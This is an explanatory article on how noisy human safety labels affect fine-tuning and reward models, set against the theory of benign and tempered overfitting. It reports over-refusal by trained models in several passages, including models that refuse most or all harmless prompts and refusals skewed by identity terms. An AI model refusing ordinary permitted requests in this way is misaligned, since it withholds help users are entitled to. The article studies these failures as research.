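# Fitting Noisy Human Safety Labels in Fine-Tuning: Does It Harm or Help Generalization?

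## What it means to fit a noisy safety label

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples that shape its behaviour. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model which requests to refuse. The examples rest on human judgements, and people who judge the same request often disagree, misread their instructions or make mistakes, so some of the recorded judgements are wrong. A large model can learn to reproduce every recorded judgement, including the wrong ones. Classical statistical theory predicts that such a model will do badly on new cases, but the newer theory of benign overfitting shows that under some conditions it does not. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that fit every noisy example and still approach the best possible accuracy as the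 training set grows.

A safety label is a human judgement that developers use to train safe behaviour. A refusal label is a training example in which the model refuses or complies with a prompt. A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better or safer. Label noise is disagreement between the recorded label and the label the trainer wants the model to learn. The noise rate, ε, is the share of training labels that are wrong.

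### How the labels enter training

Refusal labels enter through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. For a prompt x and a target response y, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to the next token. This is the loss of ordinary pretraining, except that, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trainers mask out the prompt, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict users.

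According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making about 5% of the training mix refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. But training only on refusals can make a model refuse harmless prompts too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models trained this way refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did by the thirtieth. So the data must also contain examples of compliance, and a label can be wrong in either direction, by marking a harmless prompt for refusal or a harmful one for compliance.

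Preference labels usually enter through a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical score r. The standard recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the model it started as. The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors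 wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked four to nine responses per prompt for the reward model. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: multiply the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and renormalise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for r instead. The score becomes β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, that term cancels, and the loss for one pair is

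−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The expression inside the outer brackets is the reward margin. Training increases it on every pair, whether or not the label is correct.

A preference label also marks only which of two responses is safer, and both may be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset in which a user asks how to conceal a license plate to take free gas, and the chosen response offers advice on hiding it. A model that fits this label perfectly can learn to help with such requests.

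### When a model has fitted its labels

Interpolation means training until the model reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. With refusal labels, the model must refuse every training prompt marked for refusal and comply with the rest, which is a much weaker requirement than reproducing each target response word for word. A reward model must score the chosen response above the rejected one in every pair. For DPO, the reward margin must be positive on every pair. Im and Li (2025) use the same criterion for a correctly ranked pair in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*

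Much of the theory uses a different condition, zero squared error, which requires the output to equal the label exactly. With labels of +1 and −1, an output of 0.3 on a positive example has the right sign but a squared error of 0.49. Fitting to zero squared loss is therefore a stronger condition than matching the sign of every noisy label, as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) note in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*.

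Reward models and DPO both use logistic loss, which no finite model can reduce to zero. A margin of 1 leaves a loss of 0.31, a margin of 5 leaves 0.007, and a margin of 10 leaves 0.00005. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a linear classifier can classify every example correctly, the loss falls roughly as one over the number of steps, while the weights grow without bound as the logarithm of the number of steps.

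Im and Li's comparison of DPO with IPO and SLiC shows how much the choice of loss matters. IPO uses the squared loss (z − ½)² on the margin z, so it pulls every pair, flipped or not, to a margin of exactly one half. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero for any margin of at least 1. DPO's loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows. All three can rank every training pair as labeled and still produce quite different models, which matters when a theorem about squared error is used as evidence about DPO.

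If the average logistic training loss over n pairs is below 0.693/n, the model must have interpolated the labels, meaning that it ranks every pair as labeled. A single misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.693, which would be enough to bring the average to 0.693/n or higher. A model can also rank every pair as labeled at a far higher average loss.

Training often stops well before any of this happens. Lambert reports that most practitioners give a reward model a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. SFT can run longer. The InstructGPT team trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving, even though the loss on held-out data began to worsen after one.

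### Identical prompts with conflicting labels

A model can interpolate a dataset, or reach zero training error on it, only if identical inputs always carry identical labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) calls such a dataset consistent. If ten people label the same prompt and seven choose refusal, any single decision the model makes will contradict at least three of their labels.

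A model that outputs probabilities can fit those ten labels more sensibly, because the logistic loss is lowest when it gives refusal a probability of exactly 0.7. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) uses the general result that the best possible prediction under logarithmic loss is the true frequency of each label. The same is true of preferences. If seven of ten people prefer response A to response B, the best score difference is log(7/3), about 0.85, so the margin no longer grows without limit.

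Developers commonly discard information about labeller disagreement before training. If seven of ten labellers choose "refuse" and three disagree, a majority vote leaves only the label "refuse", and a model can learn to predict it with a probability approaching 100%. Rewording the prompt slightly for each labeller has a similar effect, because a large enough model can use accidental differences between the ten versions to fit each label separately.

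### Random errors, patterned errors and honest disagreement

Random noise affects each example with the same probability, whatever its content. This is the standard assumption in theoretical work. For example, *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) flips each preference with a fixed probability below one half. Some authors instead replace a share of the labels with coin tosses. A coin toss is right half the time, so randomising 20% of labels gives a noise rate of 10%.

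Systematic noise depends on the content of the example or on who labelled it, so a model can learn its pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) contrasts random flips in Anthropic's HH preference data with flips chosen by response length, which train the model to prefer shorter responses. Im and Li also study a milder case, in which labellers err more often the closer the two responses are in quality. These errors depend on content too, but the correct label is still the more likely one for any given pair, so enough data would favour the correct response.

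Errors that mostly run in one direction are worse. Suppose labellers mark 30% of harmless prompts for refusal (ρ₀ = 0.3) and never make the opposite mistake (ρ₁ = 0). Nikolaou gives the resulting threshold as (½ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), which is about 0.29 here. A model that predicts the recorded labels as accurately as possible will therefore refuse any prompt with more than a 29% chance of deserving refusal, when the trainer intended 50%. It will still handle clear cases correctly, but it will refuse many borderline harmless requests. Test labels with the same bias will not reveal the problem. Interpolation has little to do with it, because a model that memorised none of the errors would shift its threshold just as far.

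Some examples have no single right label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement over safety labels to three sources: labellers who misunderstand the task or make mistakes, ambiguous policies, and people who hold different values. A rule against "offensive language", for example, leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. Better quality control fixes mistaken labels but doesn't resolve differences in values, and a majority vote treats both alike. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement in DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings. Calling such labels noisy assumes that the trainer has already decided whose judgement the model should learn. Other groups' labels then act as systematic noise, because they follow a pattern of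 their own.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The performance gap between a model trained on noisy labels and one trained on clean labels measures how much the noise reduces performance, but it does not show that fitting the noise caused the reduction. A model whose training stopped long before it memorised any errors has also learned from worse data, and may trail the clean model by just as much.

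Removing suspect labels changes the dataset in more than one way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. If a model trained on the remaining pairs behaves better, the improvement may come from having fewer label errors or from the sharper contrast within those pairs. A filter can also delete correct labels on hard prompts, where they would help the model most.

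Of the three comparisons, only comparing the final model with earlier checkpoints from the same training run, on a fixed noisy dataset, directly tests whether fitting noisy labels does harm. If an earlier checkpoint does better on new prompts, the later fitting hurt. Early stopping means ending training before the model has fitted all its labels. A proof of benign overfitting can't replace this comparison because, as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out, it shows that the interpolating model can do well but doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better.

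### A thousand refusal labels, a hundred of them wrong

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects refusal labels for 1,000 different prompts, and 100 of the labels, scattered at random, are wrong. One wrong label marks "How do I kill a frozen process?" for refusal. The developer trains three models on this data until each reproduces all 1,000 labels, then tests them on new prompts with carefully checked labels. Their error rates are 2%, 10% and 30%.

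The model with 2% error has stored the 100 mistakes as isolated exceptions. It refuses the question about the frozen process because it memorised that refusal, but it explains how to force-quit a stuck program because the many correct labels on similar prompts outweigh the one wrong label. Nikolaou builds a simple learner of this kind, which looks up any input it has seen before and takes a majority vote on everything else.

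The model with 10% error answers each new prompt by copying the label of the most similar training prompt. It refuses the question about the stuck program too. If similar prompts should get the same label, one copied label in ten is wrong, so the model's error on new prompts equals the noise rate.

The model with 30% error has generalized from the bad labels. To fit the wrong label on the question about killing a frozen process, it learned something like a rule against killing, so it now also refuses questions about killing weeds and mosquitoes. Its error rate on new questions is three times the 10% error rate in its training labels.

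| Model | What decides a new prompt | Error on checked labels | Error if 10% of test labels are also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores exceptions | Majority of similar examples | 2% | 11.6% |
| Copies | Single most similar example | 10% | 18% |
| Spreads mistakes | Rules bent to fit the errors | 30% | 34% |

The last column assumes fresh random errors in the test set. Its 18% figure equals 2ε(1 − ε), which Harel and colleagues derive for certain interpolating networks under independent noise. Noisy test labels make the best model look much worse than it is and narrow the gaps between all three models.

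These models all have zero training error and have memorised the same amount of label noise, so neither measure can distinguish them. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating model stores the same amount of label noise, which here would be about 469 bits if each label had an independent 10% chance of being wrong. He compares the models to students who have all memorised an answer key with typos, but who may differ in whether they repeat the typos when answering new questions. In Nikolaou's simulation with 4,096 examples, five learners fitted essentially all of the same kind of noisy labels, but their error above the best achievable ranged from 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points.

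The 2% model looks like a case of benign overfitting, but one test score cannot establish that, because the term strictly describes what happens as the data grow. The copying model is a standard case of tempered overfitting, in which some extra error remains but does not ruin the model. Whether the 30% model overfits harmfully depends on its earlier checkpoints. If its error was 6% halfway through training, fitting the last labels made it worse, but if its error never fell below 30%, it was a poor model all along. By the same test, the copying model's overfitting would be harmful as well as tempered if an earlier checkpoint had 3% error.

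All of this assumed that the errors were scattered. Suppose instead that all 100 wrong labels are on harmless questions about medication, and that the data contain hardly any other medication questions. The model that stored exceptions would then have too few correctly labelled neighbours to outvote the wrong ones, so it would refuse nearly everyone who asked about a dose of ibuprofen.

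## How inconsistent human safety labels are

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that dropping the least consistent raters from a set of safety judgements reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Details in their appendix show that both effects are smaller than these figures. The direction of the shift matters more than its size because the less consistent raters were also more permissive, so any errors they make would not cancel out.

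The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for studying disagreement about harm. A language model wrote eleven versions of each of 5,692 seed requests, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. An algorithm then picked 150 of these versions, 64% of them from the three middle levels of harm, and 100 people rated every one from 0 to 100. The figures therefore mostly describe borderline requests. A refusal dataset made up of clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests would probably show much less disagreement.

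### The same rater, asked twice

Someone who holds an opinion should give roughly the same answer when asked the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking this by repeating an item later, rewording it, reordering the options, or asking about related items. They ran the repetition and rewording checks on existing data.

To study repeated ratings, the researchers used PRISM, a collection of scored chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion to report, and 14 to people forming opinions on the spot. These are the researchers' own interpretations, and because they looked only at contradictory cases, the 44 cases don't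 show how often people contradict themselves.

PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases the same person rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

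Individual swings like that look random, but the averages for the reactor prompts differ too: 79.6 for the version with the alarms and 64.7 for the other. A model could learn that difference from the labels, even though it concerns the wording and not the danger. (One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader might reasonably find "ignoring alarms" the more reckless phrase.)

### Which way the inconsistency leans

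To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or child harm, and computed a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance of equally many scores picked at random from the same rater)

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores on privacy prompts vary as much as a small random sample of that rater's scores. Most raters averaged below 1. Raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points lower than those of the more consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65.

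The 13.19 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five raters, with a rating of 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. Panels of consistent raters reached a different majority verdict from panels of all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Panels of inconsistent raters differed on 11 prompts, and the published percentage seems to add the two counts together. Small panels are unstable anyway. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will still call it harmless about 41% of the time.

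The lean also has a less worrying possible explanation. PluriHarms deliberately mixes levels of harm, so one theme can contain both innocent and dangerous requests. A rater who marks anything about drugs as harmful will get a low inconsistency ratio and a high average rating, while one who distinguishes a question about preventing overdoses from a request for a synthesis route will get a higher ratio and a lower average. The measure would then rate the more discerning rater as less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

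Developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Traits do help predict how severe a rater will be. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% once the model included interactions between them. Those percentages understate how much of the disagreement between raters traits explain, since most of the variance comes from differences between the prompts.

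### The audit of Anthropic's dataset

Much of the published work on noisy preference labels uses HH-RLHF, the Helpful and Harmless dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. For its harmless portion, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two responses, without a definition of harm from Anthropic. The dataset labels the other response "chosen".

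In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen conversations in this portion. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the topic was harmful. They judged another 44.5% harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and the remaining 43.7% harmful. They labelled each conversation only once, so the audit has no agreement rate.

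That 43.7% is not a noise rate, because a preference label can be correct even when both responses are harmful.

The team then trained three older models on the data with DPO, choosing models without earlier safety training so that any caution would come from HH-RLHF. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. After training on the helpful portion alone, it refused about 0.1% of each. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of outputs from the model trained on the full dataset, often in replies that claimed not to understand the question.

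The model also refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every training example with an identity term in the prompt cut refusals of safe prompts to 23%, which is consistent with the model having linked certain groups with harm. However, refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, to 49%, so the change may be partly because the model became less cautious in general.

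### How many labels are wrong

Published estimates of label noise in HH-RLHF range from about 25% to 38.97%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report the lower figure in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten score differences for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the models, on average, scored the response the labeller had rejected higher than the one the labeller had chosen.

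These reward models had trained on the same labels they contradicted, so they had not fit every label in their training data. If training had continued until they did, every difference would have been positive, and the same method would have estimated a noise rate of zero. The 25% estimate therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

A separate check on validation data supports the method. GPT-4's choice matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average difference, 54.4% of pairs near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, such as one toward fuller answers, so their agreement is not independent proof that a label is wrong. Some pairs also have no obvious right answer. For example, when a user wants help with a running routine, one response asks what kind of running interests them and the other asks what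 kind of program they want. The average score difference for this pair was 0.0027.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked HH-RLHF with Cleanlab, a software library that uses a classifier's predictions to flag labels that look wrong. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (38.97%). HH-RLHF has only about 161,000 training pairs, so these samples are probably single responses, each marked good or bad. If so, converting the pairs to single labels may have produced many of the flags. A harmful response that beat a worse one would be marked good, and that label would look wrong based on a classifier's predictions even though the original comparison was correct.

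Cleanlab flagged just 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that also grades the severity of harm in each response. A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. If labellers always mark a harmless kind of question as dangerous, a classifier learns to predict those labels, so they would not be flagged.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares datasets by flipping some of their labels and training reward models on the results. As the share of flipped labels rose, predictions moved towards 50–50 sooner for models trained on HH-RLHF than for those trained on most other datasets, which suggests that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. But HH-RLHF also contains many pairs of similar responses, which would make a model unsure even if every label were correct.

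None of these methods can distinguish a labeller's slip from a model's mistake or an honest minority view. Suppose that for each pair of responses, 70% of people prefer the same one, and one randomly chosen person labels the pair. A model that always picks the majority's choice will differ from about 30% of the labels, even if every labeller recorded their preference correctly.

### How often people agree

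Agreement rates can be measured without a reward model, but converting them to noise rates requires assumptions. If two labellers each err independently with probability ε when choosing between two options, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would then imply that each erred 16% of the time.

For HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. That implies a noise rate of about 25% if both groups erred equally often, or 37% if the researchers were always right. Both figures are close to the two published estimates, but they don't confirm either one because they come from a single agreement rate under different assumptions. Errors that labellers share would also raise agreement and make the labels look less noisy than they are.

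*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) shows how such shared errors arise in OpenAI's own refusal labels. In one experiment, some labellers favoured responses that gave users at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. The proposed method replaces human safety ratings with a language model that checks narrow rules, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology.

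A bigger problem appeared in the data collected as a human baseline. Labellers who had spent months on similar prompts rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for varied responses but did not say how often the responses to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a low-rated refusal, so well-rated refusals outnumbered badly rated ones by three to one. Even if every rating was correct, this imbalance could teach a model to refuse too often. The first model trained on the data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

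The team repaired the data by adding refusals as examples of poor responses to harmless prompts. In a human evaluation, the retrained model still refused 15.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.9% for a model trained without safety labels.

Mu and colleagues also compared human and automatic decisions about which prompts to refuse. The two agreed about 88% of the time, weighted by the number of prompts. Agreement was lowest on prompts that the automatic system marked for compliance, where people chose some form of refusal 15% of the time.

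People agree much more on whether a response is a refusal. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, six annotators labeled the same 100 responses as refusals or compliance. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.905, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What people judged | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better, HH-RLHF | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
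| Which response is better, InstructGPT | Contractors with one another | 72.6% |
| Whether a prompt deserves refusal, Mu and colleagues | Human and automatic labels | about 88% |
| Whether a response is a refusal, *SORRY-Bench* | Six annotators | kappa of 0.905 |

The datasets differ too much for a strict ranking. Still, high agreement on whether a model refused is not evidence that people agree on whether it should have refused.

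### What noisy test labels do to a score

Developers often hold back part of a dataset for testing, so the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. If a model is right with probability a, and random flips affect a share ε of the test labels, its expected score is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + a(1 − 2ε)

If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect model scores 75% against those labels. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 72.5% (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25), and one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%.

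The 5-point gap between the 95% and 90% models has shrunk to 2.5 points, which makes it much harder to detect. With clean labels, about 220 test prompts per model would make the gap twice its standard error. With 25% of labels flipped, it would take about 2,600. With a small test set, researchers could easily miss the harm or benefit of fitting the last few noisy labels.

Correcting the score afterwards requires knowing the noise rate, ε. A score of 72.5% means 95% accuracy if ε is 25%, but only 87.5% if it is 20%. If ε is 38.97%, even a perfect model would match no more than 61% of the labels on average. So if a reward model matches well over 61% of a large set of held-out labels, either the noise rate is below 38.97% or the errors are not random and the model has learned to predict some of them.

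Predictable labelling errors can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that 25% of the test labels are wrong because labellers consistently misapplied one rule. A model that follows the rule correctly scores 75%, while a model that has learned the labellers' mistake scores 100%. Further fitting that teaches a model this mistake therefore raises its test score while making the model worse.

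### Random and independent errors

Theorists usually assume that labeling errors are random and independent of each other. Some of the inconsistency in real labels looks like this. For example, no obvious pattern explains why someone would score the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100.

Much of the remaining inconsistency depends on content. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement on prompts of moderate to high harm, and raters' backgrounds changed how much weight they gave to particular harms, such as harm to children. For this reason, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reject a fixed flip rate and let the probability of a flip vary with the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the difference in reward between the two responses. They assume this pattern rather than measuring labellers' errors, but it is closer to the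 evidence than a single rate for every pair.

Label errors aren't independent either, because one unclear instruction or one labeller's habit can affect many similar prompts at once. Suppose eleven similar prompts should all receive the same label. If each label has its own 25% chance of being wrong, most of the labels will be wrong only about 3% of the time. If one person labels all eleven and has a 25% chance of misreading the rule, all eleven will be wrong 25% of the time. The expected noise rate is the same in both cases, but a model that follows the majority label among similar prompts would be wrong about seven times as often in the second.

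## Proofs that fitting noise can be harmless, and their conditions

Theorists understand harmless noise-fitting best in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each label equals the best linear prediction plus a random error with variance σ². With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce every label. The paper's theorem concerns the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. In fine-tuning, the closest equivalent is the smallest change to the pretrained weights that fits every label.

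### How weak directions absorb errors

Inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Among prompts, a high-variance direction might separate medical questions from programming questions, while a low-variance one might reflect small differences in wording. The covariance matrix of the features describes this variation, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along its eigenvectors.

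Suppose a model has p weak directions, all with the same small variance. If a training label is too high by e, the model can fit it by adding a small multiple of that example's own weak features to its weights. This raises the prediction for that example by e but changes the prediction for a new input by only about e/√p, because the weak features of two different inputs barely overlap. With a million weak directions, for example, fitting an error of size 1 changes other predictions by about 0.001. With n independent errors of variance σ², these changes add up to a variance of about σ²n/p in the prediction for a new input.

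Real directions differ in strength, so Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after removing the k strongest:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If p equally strong directions remain, both ranks equal p. If the remaining directions differ in strength, both ranks are lower than the number of directions, and rₖ is never larger than Rₖ.

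The theorem uses the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds this much squared error on new inputs:

σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ)

The first term is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples. The second is the error that the stored errors add to predictions on new inputs. Bartlett and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound of this form, so having many weak directions is necessary as well as sufficient. If k must reach a constant fraction of n before the remaining directions qualify, the added error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

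### A thousand examples and ten strong directions

With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and a million equally weak ones, k = 10 and Rₖ = 1,000,000, so the noise adds about σ²(0.01 + 0.001) = 0.011σ² to the test error. Most of this comes from estimating the ten strong weights, and a model that used only those ten directions would also have this error. Interpolation itself adds about 0.001σ².

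With only 2,000 weak directions, the formula gives σ²(0.01 + 0.5) = 0.51σ², because the examples' weak features overlap enough for each stored error to disturb many other predictions. The formula omits constant factors, so the true added error can be higher. For Gaussian inputs with p equally weak directions and no strong ones, the exact value is σ²n/(p − n − 1), which is about σ² for 2,000 directions and still about 0.001σ² for a million.

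Weak directions absorb less noise when their variances are unequal. If 100 of the million weak directions held half of the total weak variance, r₁₀ would be only about 200, far below n. Under the theorem, those 100 directions would then count as strong, so k would rise to 110 and the error from fitting noise would increase tenfold, to about 0.111σ².

The weak directions must also have low enough variance, or the model will use them to fit the true signal as well as the noise. Suppose each strong direction has a variance of 1. If each of the million weak directions has a variance of 0.00001, the model recovers about 99% of the correct weight on each strong direction. At a variance of 0.01, it recovers only about 9%. The theorem has a separate error term for this, which is small only when r₀ is well below n.

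### Why classification is more forgiving

A model that recovers 9% of each correct weight predicts numbers badly, but it may still get their signs right. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) analysed this difference in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, for Gaussian features and randomly flipped labels of +1 and −1. Their analysis depends on how much of the true signal survives in a model's predictions and how much irrelevant features contaminate them.

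If a tenth of the signal survives and the contamination is a hundredth of the signal's original size, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)² + 0.01², or 81% of the error from always predicting zero. Yet the model gets the sign wrong only about 3% of the time, because the surviving signal is ten times as large as the contamination. Depending on the spectrum of the features, the same interpolating model can succeed at both regression and classification, fail at both, or succeed only at classification.

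Muthukumar and colleagues also show that, with enough weak directions, squared loss and logistic loss lead to the same classifier. In that setting, results about squared error carry over to the logistic loss that reward models and DPO use, if training runs to convergence.

Deciding whether to refuse a prompt and choosing the safer of two responses are both classification problems. RLHF also depends on the size of the reward. If interpolation shrinks every reward to a tenth of its correct value, the reward model still ranks every pair correctly, but the shrinkage has the same effect on RLHF as multiplying the penalty β by ten. The resulting language model would stay much closer to its starting point than the developer intended.

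### From linear models to neural networks

Real networks are not linear in their weights, but Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and each cluster has its own correct label. After gradient descent has fitted all n labels, the error on new labels with the same noise rate ε is at most

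ε + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (Cd))

where d is the number of input dimensions and C is a large constant. No classifier could get below ε if the test labels contain random flips, so the network is close to optimal when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than d. The proof requires d to be at least about n² log n, which for 1,000 examples means roughly 7 million dimensions, before multiplying by C. It also requires a noise rate below 1/C.

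Frei and colleagues even allow label errors that depend on the input, including some systematic ones. But the data have so many dimensions that the network can learn little from a thousand examples beyond the difference between the two clusters, so it can't learn an error pattern that lies in the other dimensions. Safety data are less protected from systematic errors, because a language model can easily recognise questions about medication and so can also learn a mistake that affects all of them.

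*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold between benign and harmful overfitting for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Its two-layer model reads two tokens, one carrying the signal that determines the correct label and the other carrying random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is roughly the length of the signal vector divided by the length of the noise vector. With n training examples, overfitting is benign if the SNR is at least some constant divided by √n, and harmful if it is at most some constant divided by √n. The threshold is an SNR of around 0.01 for 10,000 examples, and four times as much data would halve it.

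We can infer little about actual language models from this threshold. Even with an SNR of 1, the proof requires at least n⁴ dimensions, or a trillion for 1,000 examples. The harmful result also holds when no labels are flipped, because the model memorises the examples by their noise tokens, so it isn't specific to wrong labels. The published definition of the data also ties the signal to the recorded label, though it probably should have used the true label. Taken literally, the definition means the signal never contradicts the label, so the model would have no contradictions to memorise.

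### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Besides benign and tempered overfitting, Mallinar and colleagues describe a catastrophic kind, in which a classifier's error approaches that of random guessing as the training set grows.

The copying model in the earlier example of 1,000 refusal labels uses one-nearest-neighbour classification. This method is tempered, meaning its error stays near the 10% noise rate however much data there is. A majority vote among three near neighbours would cut the error to 2.8%. Letting the number of neighbours grow slowly with the data removes the extra error entirely, but the method then no longer reproduces the wrong training labels.

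The distinction also applies to kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. Mallinar and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), with α above 1, interpolation adds an error of (α − 1)σ² in the limit. An exponent of 1.1 therefore adds 0.1σ², and an exponent of 2 adds σ². In this setting, Bartlett and colleagues find benign overfitting only when the eigenvalues fall almost exactly as 1/i, with an extra logarithmic factor that keeps their sum finite.

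These findings are compatible with the million-direction example because the two theories describe different limits. Mallinar and colleagues keep the problem's dimension fixed as the dataset grows, whereas benign overfitting in linear regression is most common when the dimension grows faster than the dataset. Collecting more labels for one pretrained model is closer to the fixed-dimension case, while training ever larger models on the same labels is closer to the growing-dimension case. Mallinar and colleagues also trained image classifiers until they fit their noisy training labels perfectly, and the extra error persisted as the training set grew.

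### Too few directions, or the wrong kind of model

Having more parameters than examples does not by itself make fitting noise harmless. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, prove that if the number of parameters is a fixed multiple of the number of examples, a linear classifier that interpolates randomly flipped labels keeps some extra error however much data it has. This extra error vanishes if the labels are correct. With flipped labels, its proven minimum is small, never exceeding 2.3% and shrinking rapidly as the number of parameters per example rises.

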